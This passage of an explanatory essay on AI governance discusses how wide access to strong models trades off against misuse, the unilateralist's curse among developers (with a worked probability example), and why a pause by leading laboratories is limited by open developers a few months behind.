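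Wider access to strong models would make exclusive control harder, but it would also give those models to people who want to do harm. Bostrom gives the example of a future in which it is cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism and extremely expensive to protect against it. The more people have the technology, the more likely one of them is to release the organism, deliberately or by accident. If defence turns out to be easier than attack, wide access is much less worrying.

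Careful developers can also cause trouble, because they disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious developer decides for everybody. Suppose a system is dangerous, and each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, although very few could have afforded a frontier model.

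An agreement to slow down is easier to reach when only a few companies can train the best models, but their lead over open developers limits how long they can pause on their own. If all the leading laboratories stopped for a year and open developers four months behind carried on at the same speed, the open models would catch up in four months and be eight months ahead by the end. Catching up would probably take longer, because the open developers would have no newer closed models to learn from. A longer pause would also need the agreement of the open developers, or of the governments and chip suppliers they depend on.
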